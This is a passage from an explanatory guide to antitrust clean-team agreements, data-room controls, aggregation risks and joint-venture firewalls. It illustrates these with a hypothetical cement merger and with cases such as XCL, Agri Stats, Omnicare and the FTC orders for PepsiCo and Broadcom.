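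All three of these 2026 agreements require prompt notice if data reach the wrong person, and Advanced Medical Solutions and Fuller must also ensure the Panel is told. Intertek and EQT also promise to help each other recover the data and stop any use of them. Suppose Alder's treasurer accidentally emails Birch's kiln costs to Alder's sales director. Alder can delete the email and find out who opened it, but it can't make the director forget the costs. Birch could ask for an extra clause requiring anyone who receives data by mistake to stay out of bids against Birch, as if they had been on the clean team.

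If Alder used the costs anyway, Birch would have trouble proving its loss. It would have to show that Alder won a contract because of the leaked number, and Alder could say it had made a good guess. The Advanced Medical Solutions agreement therefore states that money may be an inadequate remedy, and that the company may ask a court for an order against an actual or threatened breach without proving special damages. The Intertek agreement has no such clause, although English courts can grant these orders without one. An order is most useful before the harm happens, for instance before Alder sends its bid, which is another reason to insist on prompt notice.

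### The XCL judgment

None of these contracts tells Birch what an American authority would accept as a minimum. The closest thing to an answer is a settlement in the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025). The department had accused three oil companies, XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, of gun jumping, which in their case included sharing sensitive data with almost no limits. While any future deal of theirs is under review, the settlement bars them from exchanging prices, contract offers and non-public facts about customers, drilling, production and sales of competing products. They may still share what "reasonable and customary" due diligence or integration planning requires, on these conditions:

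- Antitrust counsel supervises the work.
- Recipients use the information only for due diligence or integration planning, and pass it only to people who do or supervise that work.
- No employee "directly responsible" for marketing, pricing or selling a competing product receives it.
- Recipients delete or destroy it if the deal does not close.

The companies must put the last three conditions into a non-disclosure agreement.

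A settlement of this kind needs a judge's finding that it is in the public interest. The Department of Justice's list of filings in the case, *U.S. v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC, et al* (2025), shows that the government asked for approval in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted the request in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) on 4 February 2026 and said that the final judgment would follow separately. The government had received one public comment, asking about share prices and the cost of petrol, and made no changes in response. The judge found the terms clear enough to enforce and noted that the banned conduct closely matched what the companies had allegedly done.

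The Intertek agreement is stricter than these conditions in several ways. It requires the companies to name the employees who join the team, excludes people who work on strategy and research, and adds a cooling-off period. The Department of Justice settlement has much stronger enforcement. For ten years, the oil companies must train their relevant staff annually and collect a signed certification from each of them. They must act within three business days of learning about a violation and notify the government within ten. Officials can inspect their records and interview their employees, and a company that breaks the rules can be held in contempt of court.

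The conditions also apply only from the signing of an agreement or letter of intent until the waiting period ends or the parties abandon the deal. If Alder and Birch were under this order, it would not cover the first round of bidding, when several competitors may be reading Birch's files, or the days between the end of the waiting period and closing. The Sherman Act still applies during both periods. The department wrote the terms to stop the companies under the order from repeating their conduct, so other companies should treat them as a minimum.

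Brazil and the European Union have official guidance instead. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, recommends clean teams in its 2015 guidelines on gun jumping and says they can consist of employees, independent consultants or both. It also suggests a "parlor room", a controlled setting in which executives of the two companies can discuss the deal. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines describe a clean team as a restricted group who take no part in the company's commercial operations and follow strict confidentiality rules. That probably excludes more people than the American settlement does, such as a purchasing manager who works in commercial operations but never sets prices or talks to customers. Unlike the settlement, however, the guidelines can't be enforced through contempt of court.

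### What data room controls can stop

Birch's data room can enforce some of the promises in the agreement. Other controls only help Birch find out afterwards what went wrong.

| Control | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate clean team folder | People without permission opening the file | A file that Birch puts in the wrong folder |
| View-only access | Downloading, printing and forwarding | Notes, photographs of the screen and memory |
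| Watermark with the reader's name and the time | Nothing directly, though it discourages copying and helps trace a leaked page | Numbers that someone retypes |
| Access log | Nothing; it records who opened which file, and when | What the reader remembered or repeated |
| Redaction | Reading the deleted text | Clues left elsewhere in the document |

Separate folders are the strongest of these because they keep people out altogether. The planners on the AB InBev and SABMiller combination had a non-sensitive part of the data room for people outside the clean team. But folders only work if files are sorted correctly. If a Birch employee saves the customer contracts under "Quarry permits", Alder's whole deal team will be able to read them.

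FTC staff recommend that sellers stop people from downloading or emailing confidential files. This is easy for a five-year plan, which people only need to read, but harder for cost data, because an economist can't build a valuation model from a spreadsheet that can't leave the data room. Birch might let the outside accountants download that one file. The copy's safety would then depend on the accountants' own security, since the data room can't control or record what happens to it. On the buyer's side, FTC staff advise companies to check that employees haven't saved clean team files on shared drives. The Advanced Medical Solutions agreement requires team members to keep emails and documents containing restricted data in folders that only they can open.

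If Birch's plan for a new kiln comes up at an Alder sales meeting, the log may show that only three people opened the plan. Birch then knows whom to ask about, although the log can't show which of them talked or whether a colleague read over someone's shoulder. The log also helps honest people, since Alder could use it to support its claim that the sales director never opened the contracts.

Redaction can fail by leaving the hidden data in the file. If an employee draws a black box over a price in a PDF, the price is still there, and anyone can copy it. A spreadsheet may contain hidden columns or the full data behind a summary. Birch is safer copying only the permitted figures into a new file and then searching that file for a few names and prices that shouldn't be there.

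### How harmless files fit together

Suppose Birch gives the clean team a summary of its ten largest contracts with the names masked. The summary lists Customer C as having signed on 14 March 2025 and paying $81 a tonne. Three weeks later, Birch's lawyers prepare a list of contracts that need the customer's permission if Birch changes owner. They put it in the open folder because it includes names and signing dates but no prices or quantities. It shows that Hollow River Dam signed on 14 March 2025.

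Any member of the clean team can now work out that the dam pays $81 a tonne, because the exact date appears in both documents. Each document is reasonable on its own, and the people who masked the names did so properly. Birch could have prevented this by giving only the year in one document, provided that several of the ten customers signed in 2025.

The FTC staff's warning about late schedules applies here. Different lawyers often prepare these schedules against a deadline, and they may never have seen the masked version. Birch should have one person compare every new file with everything already in the data room, in both restricted and unrestricted folders, because a clean team member can usually open both. Bidders also have sources outside the data room. If the dam's builders had announced their cement contract in the local newspaper, deleting the date from Birch's list would not have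 helped.

### When the deal closes, fails or goes to another bidder

If Alder buys Birch, most of the restrictions can end. They should stay in place until the deal closes, even if the authorities have already approved it.

Anything the authorities make the buyer sell is an exception. The Department of Justice explains that in the oil case, the FTC let XCL and Verdun buy EP only if EP's Utah business went to another company, Crescent Energy. XCL also produced oil in Utah, so anyone at XCL who knew that business's prices and plans would be competing against it again. If Alder expects to have to sell one of Birch's kilns, it should keep that kiln's data with outside advisers, even after closing.

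If the talks fail, Birch should close the data room to Alder the same day. Under the Intertek terms, clean team members then have ten working days to return or destroy the data. The same deadline applies when somebody leaves the team, or when the disclosing party reasonably asks in writing for its data back. If the talks lapse without a clear end date, Birch can start the ten days with a written request, but it might still disagree with Alder about when the twelve-month cooling-off period began. A formal notice ending the talks would establish that date.

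Duties can also expire on a fixed date. If the talks between Fuller and Advanced Medical Solutions end, the duties in their clean team agreement last until two years after the date of their general confidentiality agreement. The longer the talks last before failing, the less protection remains, even though the buyer will probably have learned more. Talks that failed after eighteen months, for example, would leave only six months of protection.

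Follow-up is easiest to neglect when a bidder loses. Suppose another cement producer reads Birch's average prices in the first round and then loses to Alder. Birch's managers and lawyers are busy with Alder and may not follow up with the loser about old files, even though it will keep competing against Birch. Once the sale closes, Alder has the most to lose, so it should make sure it can enforce the confidentiality agreements that other bidders signed with Birch's owners.

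### Destroying the buyer's own analysis

Returning Birch's files is not enough, because Alder's team will have written its own analyses of them. The team might conclude in a valuation memo that Birch would lose money on any new contract below $70 a tonne. This conclusion appears nowhere in Birch's files, and the memo may not quote them, but the memo would be more useful to Alder's sales director than the raw kiln costs. FTC staff therefore say that requiring bidders to destroy their own analyses of confidential data makes later misuse less likely.

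The return clause in the Intertek agreement covers the other side's "Clean Team Information" but does not mention work based on it. EQT might argue that a model built by its own accountants belongs to EQT, unless the general confidentiality agreement covers this. Birch should ask for wording that includes notes, models, summaries and drafts, and should let Alder destroy these instead of returning them. Alder would not willingly hand over a memo showing the highest price it was prepared to pay, especially if the two might negotiate again.

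Some copies will survive anyway. Intertek and EQT may keep automatic back-ups and any data that the law, professional standards or existing company policies require them to keep. The Tinicum agreement exempts only data that the law requires a company to keep, and automatic archives and back-ups from which removing the information would be neither proportionate nor reasonable. Such exceptions are hard to avoid, because deleting one file from a company's back-up tapes could take weeks, and destroying documents that an authority has demanded could be a crime. A sensible compromise is for Alder's outside lawyers to keep one sealed copy of anything Alder has to preserve.

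In the end, Birch will probably get only a letter saying that Alder has complied. Under both the Intertek and Tinicum agreements, it would have to ask for that letter. None of the three British clean team agreements lets the disclosing party inspect the other side's computers. A buyer would resist such an inspection because a competitor's investigators would be searching its secret files. The investigators may find a copy that Alder forgot to delete, but finding nothing wouldn't rule out a copy on somebody's phone.

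An independent specialist could search Alder's systems and report only whether any of Birch's files remained. This would reduce the risk to Alder's secrets, but somebody would have to pay for it just after the deal had fallen through, and it still could not cover private devices. FTC staff recommend a less demanding approach, with clear instructions, consequences for breaking them, and later checks that people have followed them. For these checks, Birch can use its download records to send Alder a list of every file that left the data room, and ask each person who downloaded one to confirm in writing that it is gone. The list will be much shorter if Birch allowed only a few downloads.

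## Turning a rival's data into reports that managers may read

Alder's directors have to approve a price for Birch without reading the contracts and kiln costs that justify it. The clean team therefore writes two reports. The full analysis, with every price and customer name, stays inside the team. The directors get a short report, which must be specific enough to support a purchase of about $200 million but general enough that reading it wouldn't help Alder's sales director bid against Birch.

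### From the files to the boardroom

The team works with real names and exact figures, because masking them too early causes mistakes. An economist who sees only "Customer C" can't tell whether Alder already supplies the same builder. Suppose the team calculates that combining the companies would save $11.3 million a year: $5.2 million from moving production to cheaper kilns, $4.1 million from sharing trucks and $2 million from switching Birch to Alder's coal contract.

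To turn this into a report, the team first removes the names of customers and plants, then gives the total of the three savings as a range. An outside competition lawyer reads the draft. The lawyer might cut a sentence saying that most of the savings come from running Birch's older kiln less, because it would show Alder which of Birch's plants is expensive to run. The team then releases the report to the directors and keeps a copy to check later reports against.

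FTC staff likewise recommend that reports for managers outside the team contain only "blinded, aggregated versions" of sensitive data, and that counsel review them first. The staff also suggest that the seller consider hiring an independent agent to collect the data and pass it on only in aggregated form. Even Alder's clean team would then never see the raw figures, but it could not check them either.

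| What the clean team knows | What Alder's board may read |
|---|---|
| The price each customer pays | Nothing; the recommended price already reflects it |
| When each of the ten largest contracts expires | More than half of Birch's sales are under contract for at least another year |
| Hollow River Dam can cancel if Birch changes owner | Customers that could leave because of the sale bring in less than 10 per cent of revenue |
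| The cost per tonne at each kiln, and savings of $11.3 million a year | Savings of $10 million to $15 million a year |
| Birch may build a new kiln | The recommended price allows for Birch's investment plans |

If the clean team sets each range by going the same amount above and below its estimate, readers can recover the estimate by taking the midpoint. Fixed bands, such as $10 million to $15 million, prevent this.

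Alder's managers also know their own company's figures. Suppose the report listed the $2 million coal saving separately. If Alder's coal buyer guesses that Birch burns about 100,000 tonnes a year, the buyer can work out that Birch pays roughly $20 a tonne more than Alder. The lawyer reviewing the draft may not notice this, so an economist on the team should first try to work out Birch's figures from the report, using everything Alder's managers already know.

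### Two averages that give away a price

Averages can fail in the same way. Suppose Alder and one competitor, Birch, report their sales to a consultant, who tells both that together they sold 100 units at an average price of $104. Alder knows it sold 60 of those units at $100. Total revenue was 100 × $104 = $10,400, and Alder's share was 60 × $100 = $6,000. Birch must have earned the other $4,400 on the other 40 units, so its average price was $110.

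Rounding the average to the nearest dollar would not have helped much. The true average could lie anywhere from $103.50 to $104.50, which would put Birch's price between $108.75 and $111.25, still close enough to be useful in a bid.

In a merger between two companies, the data always comes from two contributors, so neither company should give its managers an average that covers both. Integration planners can easily make this mistake, because a forecast for the combined company will naturally include its average selling price.

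With five contributors, Alder can still subtract its own sales, but it is left with an average of the other four. This protects them fairly well as long as none is much larger than the rest and no two contributors pool their figures. The protection can disappear when a contributor leaves. Suppose five firms sold 200 units at an average of $104. One of them drops out, and the next report shows 180 units at $103. If the other four have not changed their prices or quantities, anyone who has both reports can do this calculation:

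- Revenue in the first report: 200 × $104 = $20,800
- Revenue in the second report: 180 × $103 = $18,540
- Difference: $2,260 on 20 units, or $113 a unit

Even a reader who isn't a contributor can use this calculation to find the price of the firm that left. But it is less reliable than the first calculation. If the four remaining firms had raised their prices by just 50 cents between the reports, the departed firm's true price would have been $117.50. Rounding also protects the price better here. With both averages rounded to the nearest dollar, the price could be anywhere from $103.50 to $122.50.

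The consultant could prevent this by keeping the same contributors in successive reports, or by skipping a report when a contributor leaves. Alder's clean team faces the same problem when a director asks for the savings again "without the older kiln", because subtracting one answer from the other reveals the saving from that kiln. Repeated releases of AI test results also have this weakness, and a reviewer who reads each report on its own will miss it.

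### How watching competitors weakens competition

An exchange of data may raise prices even if nobody can work out a competitor's price from it. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in the Agri Stats case, explains this through "market observability", meaning how well firms can see their competitors' strategic choices. A firm has less reason to cut its price if it expects competitors to notice and match the cut.

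Suppose Alder earns $20 on each tonne of cement and sells 150,000 tonnes a month, for a profit of $3 million. If it cuts its price by $4, it sells another 60,000 tonnes a month until its competitors respond, and its monthly profit rises to $3.36 million. Once they match the cut, Alder sells 150,000 tonnes again but earns only $16 on each, or $2.4 million a month. Over a year, the cut raises Alder's profit only if competitors take more than seven and a half months to match it. If they would see the cut in next week's industry report, Alder will probably leave its price alone, and builders will pay more even though nobody has agreed on anything.

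The same information also helps firms that collude, whether openly or by unspoken understanding. They can see who has cheated by cutting prices and punish that firm by cutting their own. This makes collusion more attractive to firms that haven't tried it.

Most of the department's warning signs are ones that Birch's lawyers looked for when sorting its records. The department adds reliability to the list because the risk grows when competitors trust the figures, for instance after a third-party audit. Averages and anonymous data are usually safer but can still be risky. A firm can sometimes learn from an average alone that it charges less than its competitors and could raise its price. The department also points to the effect on negotiations when sellers have the information and buyers don't.

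It accepts that comparisons can help a badly run plant improve. But if competitors can copy an improvement quickly, a company gains less from inventing it.

### The former American safety zone

From 1993 to 2023, American companies had numbers to follow. The Justice Department and FTC's *Statement of Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission Enforcement Policy* created a safety zone for written surveys of health care prices and wages. Unless circumstances were extraordinary, the agencies would not challenge a survey that met all of these conditions:

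- A third party, such as a consultant, university or trade association, managed it.
- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider accounted for more than 25 per cent of a statistic, on a weighted basis.
- Nobody could use the results to identify a particular provider's prices or pay.

The two numerical limits work well together. Even if a contributor with 25 per cent of the data subtracts its own figures, no competitor makes up more than a third of what remains. The limits work less well against the second calculation. A drop from five contributors to four would have put the later report outside the zone, but a drop from six to five would not, and only the last, more general condition might have excluded the report in that case.

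Our five cement producers could not have used the zone for a survey of the region's average price, because Alder sells 30 per cent of the cement. The survey would not have been illegal just because it fell outside the zone. The agencies weighed the possible harm of exchanges outside the zone against their possible benefits, though they considered exchanges of future prices very likely to be anticompetitive.

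When the Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, it called the statements "overly permissive on certain subjects, such as information sharing" and said that health care had changed. Doha Mekki, a senior official in its antitrust division, had compared keeping the zones to applying audio cassette specifications to digital streaming, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023). Global Compliance News (2023) reports that Mekki also thought the zones understated the risks of sharing information, including through third parties.

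Critics of the withdrawal objected mainly to judging each case separately, which American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* argued gives companies too little guidance. Three years later, the group's comment to the agencies, *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), added that many firms lack the expertise to work out the rules from statutes and court decisions. It proposed a new safety zone that would require a minimum number of contributors, a cap on each one's share, or both, and would recommend a delay based on how often the data change. The research centre ICLE wants the agencies to restore a different safe harbour, from the 2000 guidelines on collaboration, for competitors whose combined market share is no more than 20 per cent.

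American Action Forum also thinks Agri Stats probably operated outside the old safety zone. If so, the Agri Stats case is a poor argument for abolishing the zone. A better argument is that any fixed delay suits some industries and not others, as Birch's three-year contracts illustrate.

### Omnicare, where the exchange survived

Two court cases show how much the purpose of an exchange matters. In the first, Omnicare, the largest American pharmacy company serving nursing homes and similar institutions, sued two health insurers, UnitedHealth and PacifiCare, as their supplier. The insurers had started merger talks in January 2005 and merged that December. According to Robins Kaplan's *Seventh Circuit Affirms that Omnicare's "Gun Jumping" Claim Missed the Mark* (2011), Omnicare claimed that they exchanged sensitive information during due diligence and used it to coordinate their negotiations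 with Omnicare, which then signed a very cheap contract with PacifiCare.

According to the trial court's opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth*, the insurers signed two confidentiality agreements, which covered "confidential" and "highly confidential" information, but sometimes failed to comply with them. However, PacifiCare had kept its answers general, which helped the insurers in court.

The trial judge ended the case without a trial. Paul, Weiss quotes the judge's finding that Omnicare had produced no evidence of conduct "inconsistent with lawful conduct" by competitors in legitimate merger talks. The Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in 2011 in *Omnicare, Inc. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeals Releases Omnicare Decision Upholding Pre-Transaction Information Exchange* (2011) describes the appeal ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on information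 exchanged before a deal.

The result should only partly reassure Alder and Birch. Omnicare lost because it lacked evidence of a conspiracy, and the court did not rule that filtered information is always safe. The insurers said they were valuing a company, and the general answers helped because they fit that explanation. It would have been much harder to believe if PacifiCare had given UnitedHealth its planned offers to Omnicare.

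### What Agri Stats sent to meat processors

Agri Stats ran a data exchange among meat processors that were not merging. The government's complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), describes a standing service whose users made at least 90 per cent of America's chicken sales, about 90 per cent of its turkey sales and at least 80 per cent of its pork sales. Agri Stats took data directly from their accounting systems, audited them, converted them to common categories and sent back books of reports hundreds of pages long. Processors had to submit complete data to receive any.

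Its weekly sales reports normally covered the previous week. One line in the complaint, for marinated chicken drumsticks in jumbo trays, showed a processor how much it and the whole industry had sold, its own price, the industry's average price and the average for the most expensive quarter. The line also showed that the processor's price ranked seventh among eight sellers, and how much revenue it had lost by charging less than the others.

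Some of these product categories had only two sellers, so each seller could use the first calculation above to work out the other's price.

Other reports covered production at individual plants, including how many breeder chicks each had taken in. Breeder chicks start laying eggs at about six months old, so these numbers helped processors predict competitors' output months ahead. In 2009 the chief executive of the chicken company Sanderson Farms told investors that Agri Stats data showed "nobody's going to ramp up", and that it therefore made no sense for Sanderson to increase production.

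Agri Stats replaced plant names with line numbers, but it listed the participating companies and plants at the front of the reports. An employee of the turkey company Butterball boasted of identifying companies in one ranking "with 100% certainty". The director of competitive intelligence at Tyson, which sells chicken and pork, testified that Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places. After identifying a plant in one report, the director could find it in another by matching these figures. Tyson did this regularly and held meetings for what its staff called the "naming process". According to the complaint, processors told Agri Stats that they were unmasking the data, and Agri Stats did nothing to stop them.

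Agri Stats staff sometimes revealed prices directly. In 2016 an account manager told Cargill how many cents more or less its ground turkey cost than other suppliers' at specific grocery chains. Individual employees advised several competing processors at once, and Agri Stats had no antitrust compliance programme. It also refused to sell its reports to grocery stores and restaurants, which could have used them to bargain.

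Processors looked for products they were selling below the average price and raised their prices. Tyson began a campaign to do this in 2010, when its chicken for supermarket trays was 3.8 cents a pound below the national average. By May 2012 it had raised the average price of these products by more than 20 per cent. Executives at Tyson and the pork company Smithfield testified that they couldn't recall their companies ever using the reports to lower a price.

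These are one side's allegations, and no trial tested them. But many rest on the companies' own emails and testimony, and they describe a very different exchange from the one in Omnicare. UnitedHealth wanted to value one company, and its talks with PacifiCare lasted less than a year, whereas Agri Stats reported on nearly a whole industry for years, to the people who set that industry's prices.

### Did the reports raise prices?

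The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, tried to measure the effect in two ways. For chicken, he looked at the ten products at each end of Agri Stats' list, which ranked products by how much revenue a processor gained or lost by pricing above or below the market. In a competitive market, processors should lower high prices about as often as they raise low ones. But in the following one or two months, they were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a supposedly underpriced product as to lower the price of an overpriced one.

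For other meats, Rysman could compare prices before and after a change in reporting. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey reports in late 2019 because of private lawsuits, and it had earlier started and then ended a programme for bacon. The Justice Department gives these estimates, which account for other influences on prices:

| Product | Change in reporting | Estimated change in price |
|---|---|---|
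| Pork | Processors stopped participating | Down by up to 14.7 per cent |
| Turkey | Processors stopped participating | Down by up to 13.6 per cent |
| Bacon | Reports began | Up by more than 20 per cent |
| Bacon | Reports ended | Down by about 8.6 per cent |

Prices moved in the expected direction all four times, which is significant, but the sizes of the changes are less certain. The pork and turkey figures are upper estimates. The lawsuits that ended those reports may also have made processors more careful about raising prices, and the pandemic disrupted meat production soon afterwards. A central question at trial would have been how well Rysman's calculations separated these influences from the loss of the reports. In the chicken test, rising feed costs could make price increases more common than cuts even without Agri Stats, unless the analysis fully allowed for those costs.

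Agri Stats denied breaking the law. Before trial, it argued that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, according to WilmerHale. It also said that its reports did not disclose actual prices or production volumes, and compared them to ordinary benchmarking studies that help companies cut costs. The judge refused to end the case on these grounds.

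The company's president, Eric Scholer, defended it more broadly after the settlement. Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting* quotes him as saying that chicken processors had earned only about four cents a pound over 15 years. He added that chicken prices had fallen significantly since the company's founding and credited Agri Stats with making the industry more efficient. In Farm Policy News' *DOJ Reaches Settlement with Agri Stats Over Meat Price-Fixing* (2026), he also says the reports helped producers expand.

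Some of that may be true, since the cost reports could well have helped weaker plants improve. But low profits and falling prices don't settle the question, because prices might have fallen further without the sales reports. The efficiency argument is also weakest for those reports, because a processor can run its plant better without knowing that its drumsticks are the second cheapest of eight.

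### The proposed settlement

The Justice Department announced a settlement on 7 May 2026, shortly before the trial. Agri Stats admits nothing and pays no damages, but it must stop selling its sales reports and giving advice based on competitors' prices. It may keep reporting on costs and production, under restrictions worth comparing with the old safety zone.

| | Former safety zone | Agri Stats' remaining reports |
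|---|---|---|
| Prices | Allowed | Banned, apart from some overall profit measures |
| Age of data | More than three months | At least 45 days on average; 90 days for production decisions |
| Contributors per statistic | At least five | At least three processors |
| Largest contributor | 25 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Who may obtain the results | No rule | Anyone in the United States, with limited exceptions |

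The 45-day rule still allows some newer data, since Agri Stats can publish February's data on 1 April, when they are between 32 and 59 days old. Its monthly reports already used data that were 30 to 60 days old, so the rule mainly affects the weekly ones. The 90-day rule for production decisions, such as how many breeder chicks to take in, is a bigger change.

The share limit is also weak on its own. Suppose three processors contribute 70, 29 and 1 per cent of the data. If the second subtracts its own figures, about 99 per cent of what remains belongs to the largest. The limits on contributors and shares apply only to reports that cover at least half of American sales of a given type of meat. The settlement requires averages within each quarter of the industry to include at least three plants, but does not specify that the plants must belong to different companies.

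Agri Stats is no longer allowed to reveal which companies contributed to a report, how many did, or how they ranked. This makes the subtraction less reliable, because the processor with 29 per cent can't be sure how many competitors make up the rest, though it could often guess in an industry with so few large companies. The settlement allows Agri Stats to forbid buyers from working out whose data is in its reports, but doesn't require it to do so. A few reports on animal feed can still include anonymous figures for individual plants, but not details that might identify the plants, such as the birds' age and weight.

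The company's subsidiary Express Markets can keep selling its more general chicken price reports, which have always been available to meat buyers. Any new product category normally needs at least five processors, none with more than half of the sales, and requests from three meat buyers. These conditions are much closer to the old safety zone, which makes sense because the reports contain prices.

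A monitor whom the department chooses and the court appoints will check that Agri Stats complies with the settlement. The monitor can question employees and hire experts at the company's expense, and will normally serve for seven years. The settlement lasts ten years, though the government can ask to end it after seven.

The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, called the deal a slap on the wrist. *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026) objects that processors could post sensitive data on public websites instead, and that Agri Stats consultants can keep meeting competing processors. It also says the sales reports can continue, but the settlement orders Agri Stats to stop offering them. The objection about public websites is stronger, although buyers could read those websites too, and posting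 current prices for competitors to follow might bring a new lawsuit.

Peter Carstensen, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, told Agri-Pulse that Judge John Tunheim would probably approve the settlement. Carstensen was impressed that Minnesota and California, which are tough on antitrust, had signed it, but did not know whether it would work.

On 18 May, the court ordered Agri Stats to follow the terms while the case is pending. The 60-day public comment period began in June, after which Tunheim must decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. He seems not to have decided by late 2026. Agri Stats has also settled private lawsuits on similar terms. *DOJ Settles Agri Stats Antitrust Case* (DTN, 2026) reports two such agreements from March, over turkey and chicken, neither involving money. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that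 chicken consumers asked a court in August for final approval of a settlement that would remove competitors' prices and some rankings from the company's reports.

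## Firewalls in joint ventures and other lasting relationships

Alder and Birch meant to share data for a few months and then either merge or close the data room. Suppose they drop the merger and build a kiln together instead. Each owns half of it and buys its clinker, the burnt material they grind into cement. They still compete to sell cement to the same builders. The kiln's managers need to know how much clinker each owner will want next year, which is a good guide to how much cement each expects to sell. They will need this information every year until the kiln closes, perhaps decades later.

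A clean team suits a temporary task because its members can stay out of sales and pricing for a year or so afterwards. Few people would accept that restriction for thirty years, so the kiln's owners need a firewall around its managers. The firewall must also handle problems that hardly matter in a short exchange.

For example, small disclosures add up. Suppose the kiln's directors see its monthly output. Because the kiln has only two owners, Alder can subtract its own purchases to find Birch's. One month's figure is of little use, but after a few years Alder knows that Birch usually takes about 50,000 tonnes in June. If Birch takes 62,000 one June, it has probably won a large customer. Information from a data room would slowly go out of date, but Alder gets a new figure from the kiln every month.

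Staff also change jobs. If 20 people at the kiln can see the owners' orders, and four of them leave and are replaced each year, 40 people will have had access after five years. Some of those who leave will probably go to work for Alder or Birch, since few other companies in the region need kiln experts.

Directors are a harder problem because Alder will want its own managers on the kiln's board to look after its investment. As directors, they owe loyalty to the kiln and normally have a right to its information, but Alder pays them to help it compete with Birch.

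### Setting up the shared kiln

The owners would start by giving the kiln separate management. Its general manager works for neither owner, and its computers are separate from theirs. Each owner sends its forecasts to one planner at the kiln, who adds them up and schedules production. The planner's bonus depends on how well the kiln runs, not on how much cement Alder sells.

Next, the kiln's lawyer removes each owner's orders, forecasts and delivery addresses from the board papers before sending them out. Because monthly totals would reveal Birch's purchases, the manager could report output once a year, or tell the directors only that orders will fill at least 85 per cent of the kiln. The board needs more information for some decisions. For example, it can't sensibly approve a second kiln without knowing whether both owners would use it. An outside adviser could study the forecasts and give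 the directors a recommendation, much as a clean team would.

Filtering won't help with every item. Birch might ask for extra clinker for a dam that Alder also hopes to supply. Alder's directors should then recuse themselves, which means they don't receive the papers, they leave the room for the discussion, and they later get minutes without that item. If this happens often, Alder will have little say in a company it half owns. Alder can make recusals rarer by choosing directors who aren't involved in competitive decision-making, as the courts define it, but most of its senior managers are.

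Alder may also lend the kiln an engineer, an arrangement called secondment. During the loan, the engineer should report only to the kiln's manager, and afterward should observe a cooling-off period, as a clean team member would. With longer loans, fewer engineers work at the kiln over time, but each learns more.

Finally, an outside auditor checks once a year who opened the forecasts, which directors received which papers and where former staff now work. The auditor should also check whether the year's papers, read together, reveal either owner's orders.

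Joint venture agreements are usually private, so the best-documented firewalls are those that American authorities ordered after a company bought a business that also served its competitors. Such a purchase creates much the same problem as a joint venture.

### Dr Pepper's plans inside PepsiCo and Coca-Cola

In 2010 PepsiCo bought its two largest bottlers, which also bottled drinks for a competitor, Dr Pepper Snapple. Coca-Cola made a similar purchase that year. A bottler has to know about a planned promotion early enough to make the extra drinks, so both companies would have learned Dr Pepper's plans. The FTC charged that Coca-Cola's access to Dr Pepper's marketing information and brand plans would probably have harmed competition.

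The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2010) for PepsiCo separates bottling work from concentrate work. Bottling staff make, distribute and sell drinks. Concentrate staff deal with the flavoured base that PepsiCo sells to bottlers, and decide its price, which flavours to launch and how to advertise them. Apart from lawyers and compliance staff, only people who do bottling work and no concentrate work may see Dr Pepper's information. They may not use it to guide concentrate decisions, even if they don't reveal it. A bottling manager could therefore break the order by advising colleagues to avoid launching a drink in May, even without saying why.

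The order also bars bonuses that reward bottling staff more for selling an extra PepsiCo drink than an extra Dr Pepper one. If PepsiCo wants to give access to someone outside the bottling business, it must tell Dr Pepper the person's name, exactly what they need to see and for how long. Dr Pepper has 20 days to object, compared with Intertek's twelve hours, and FTC staff then have another ten days.

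Reporting lines were harder to separate. The bottling unit's chief commercial officer had two bosses, one of whom ran PepsiCo's wider American drinks business. The order called for a firewall between the officer and that boss. The head of the bottling unit reported to PepsiCo's chief executive, who was ultimately responsible for both kinds of work. The head therefore had to keep Dr Pepper's plans from a boss who had power over their career.

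The FTC could appoint a monitor for five years, at PepsiCo's expense, with full access to staff and records. The order lasts until September 2030, so for most of its term the FTC has had to rely on PepsiCo's annual reports on its own compliance, although officials can inspect records and interview employees on five days' notice.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2010) for Coca-Cola has nearly the same terms. Little is known publicly about how well either firewall worked. The FTC does not seem to have published a monitor's findings or accused either company of breaking its order.

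### Cisco's chip designs inside Broadcom

In 2017 the chipmaker Broadcom bought Brocade, which competed with Cisco in selling fibre channel switches. These switches connect computers to stored data. Broadcom made specialised chips for Cisco's switches, so it knew what Cisco was designing. The FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order* warned that this knowledge could help Broadcom raise prices on its own or make it easier for Brocade and Cisco to coordinate.

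Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the Broadcom group that serves Cisco must work in a separate building or, if none is available, in a separate secure section. The group has its own computer system and a locked room for Cisco's hardware. The order protects notes and analyses based on Cisco's information as well as the original files, which avoids the gap in the Intertek agreement's return clause. Cleaners and computer technicians may enter as long as they are not involved with Brocade's competing products.

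Anyone who leaves the group after seeing Cisco's information must wait twelve months before working on Brocade's competing chips or on switches. But the order exempts the head of Broadcom's specialised chip division and the corporate officers who supervise its other specialised chips. They may use Cisco's information only for Cisco's chips, yet they have the most power to act on it. Broadcom could hardly function if its senior managers had to ignore half of its chip business, so any firewall inside one company is likely to exempt some senior managers.

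A monitor served for five years unless the FTC changed the period, and had to file about eight reports: one after 30 days, then one every six months for two years, then one a year. When the FTC approved the order, it said the firewall "effectively addresses the potential for competitive harm". The FTC does not seem to have published evidence since then that would test this prediction.

### Rocket motors, with the customer as monitor

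In 2018 the missile maker Northrop Grumman paid $7.8 billion for Orbital ATK, then one of two major American suppliers of the solid rocket motors that power missiles. The FTC (2018) required Northrop to keep selling motors to competing missile makers without discrimination and to put a firewall between the motor business and the rest of the company.

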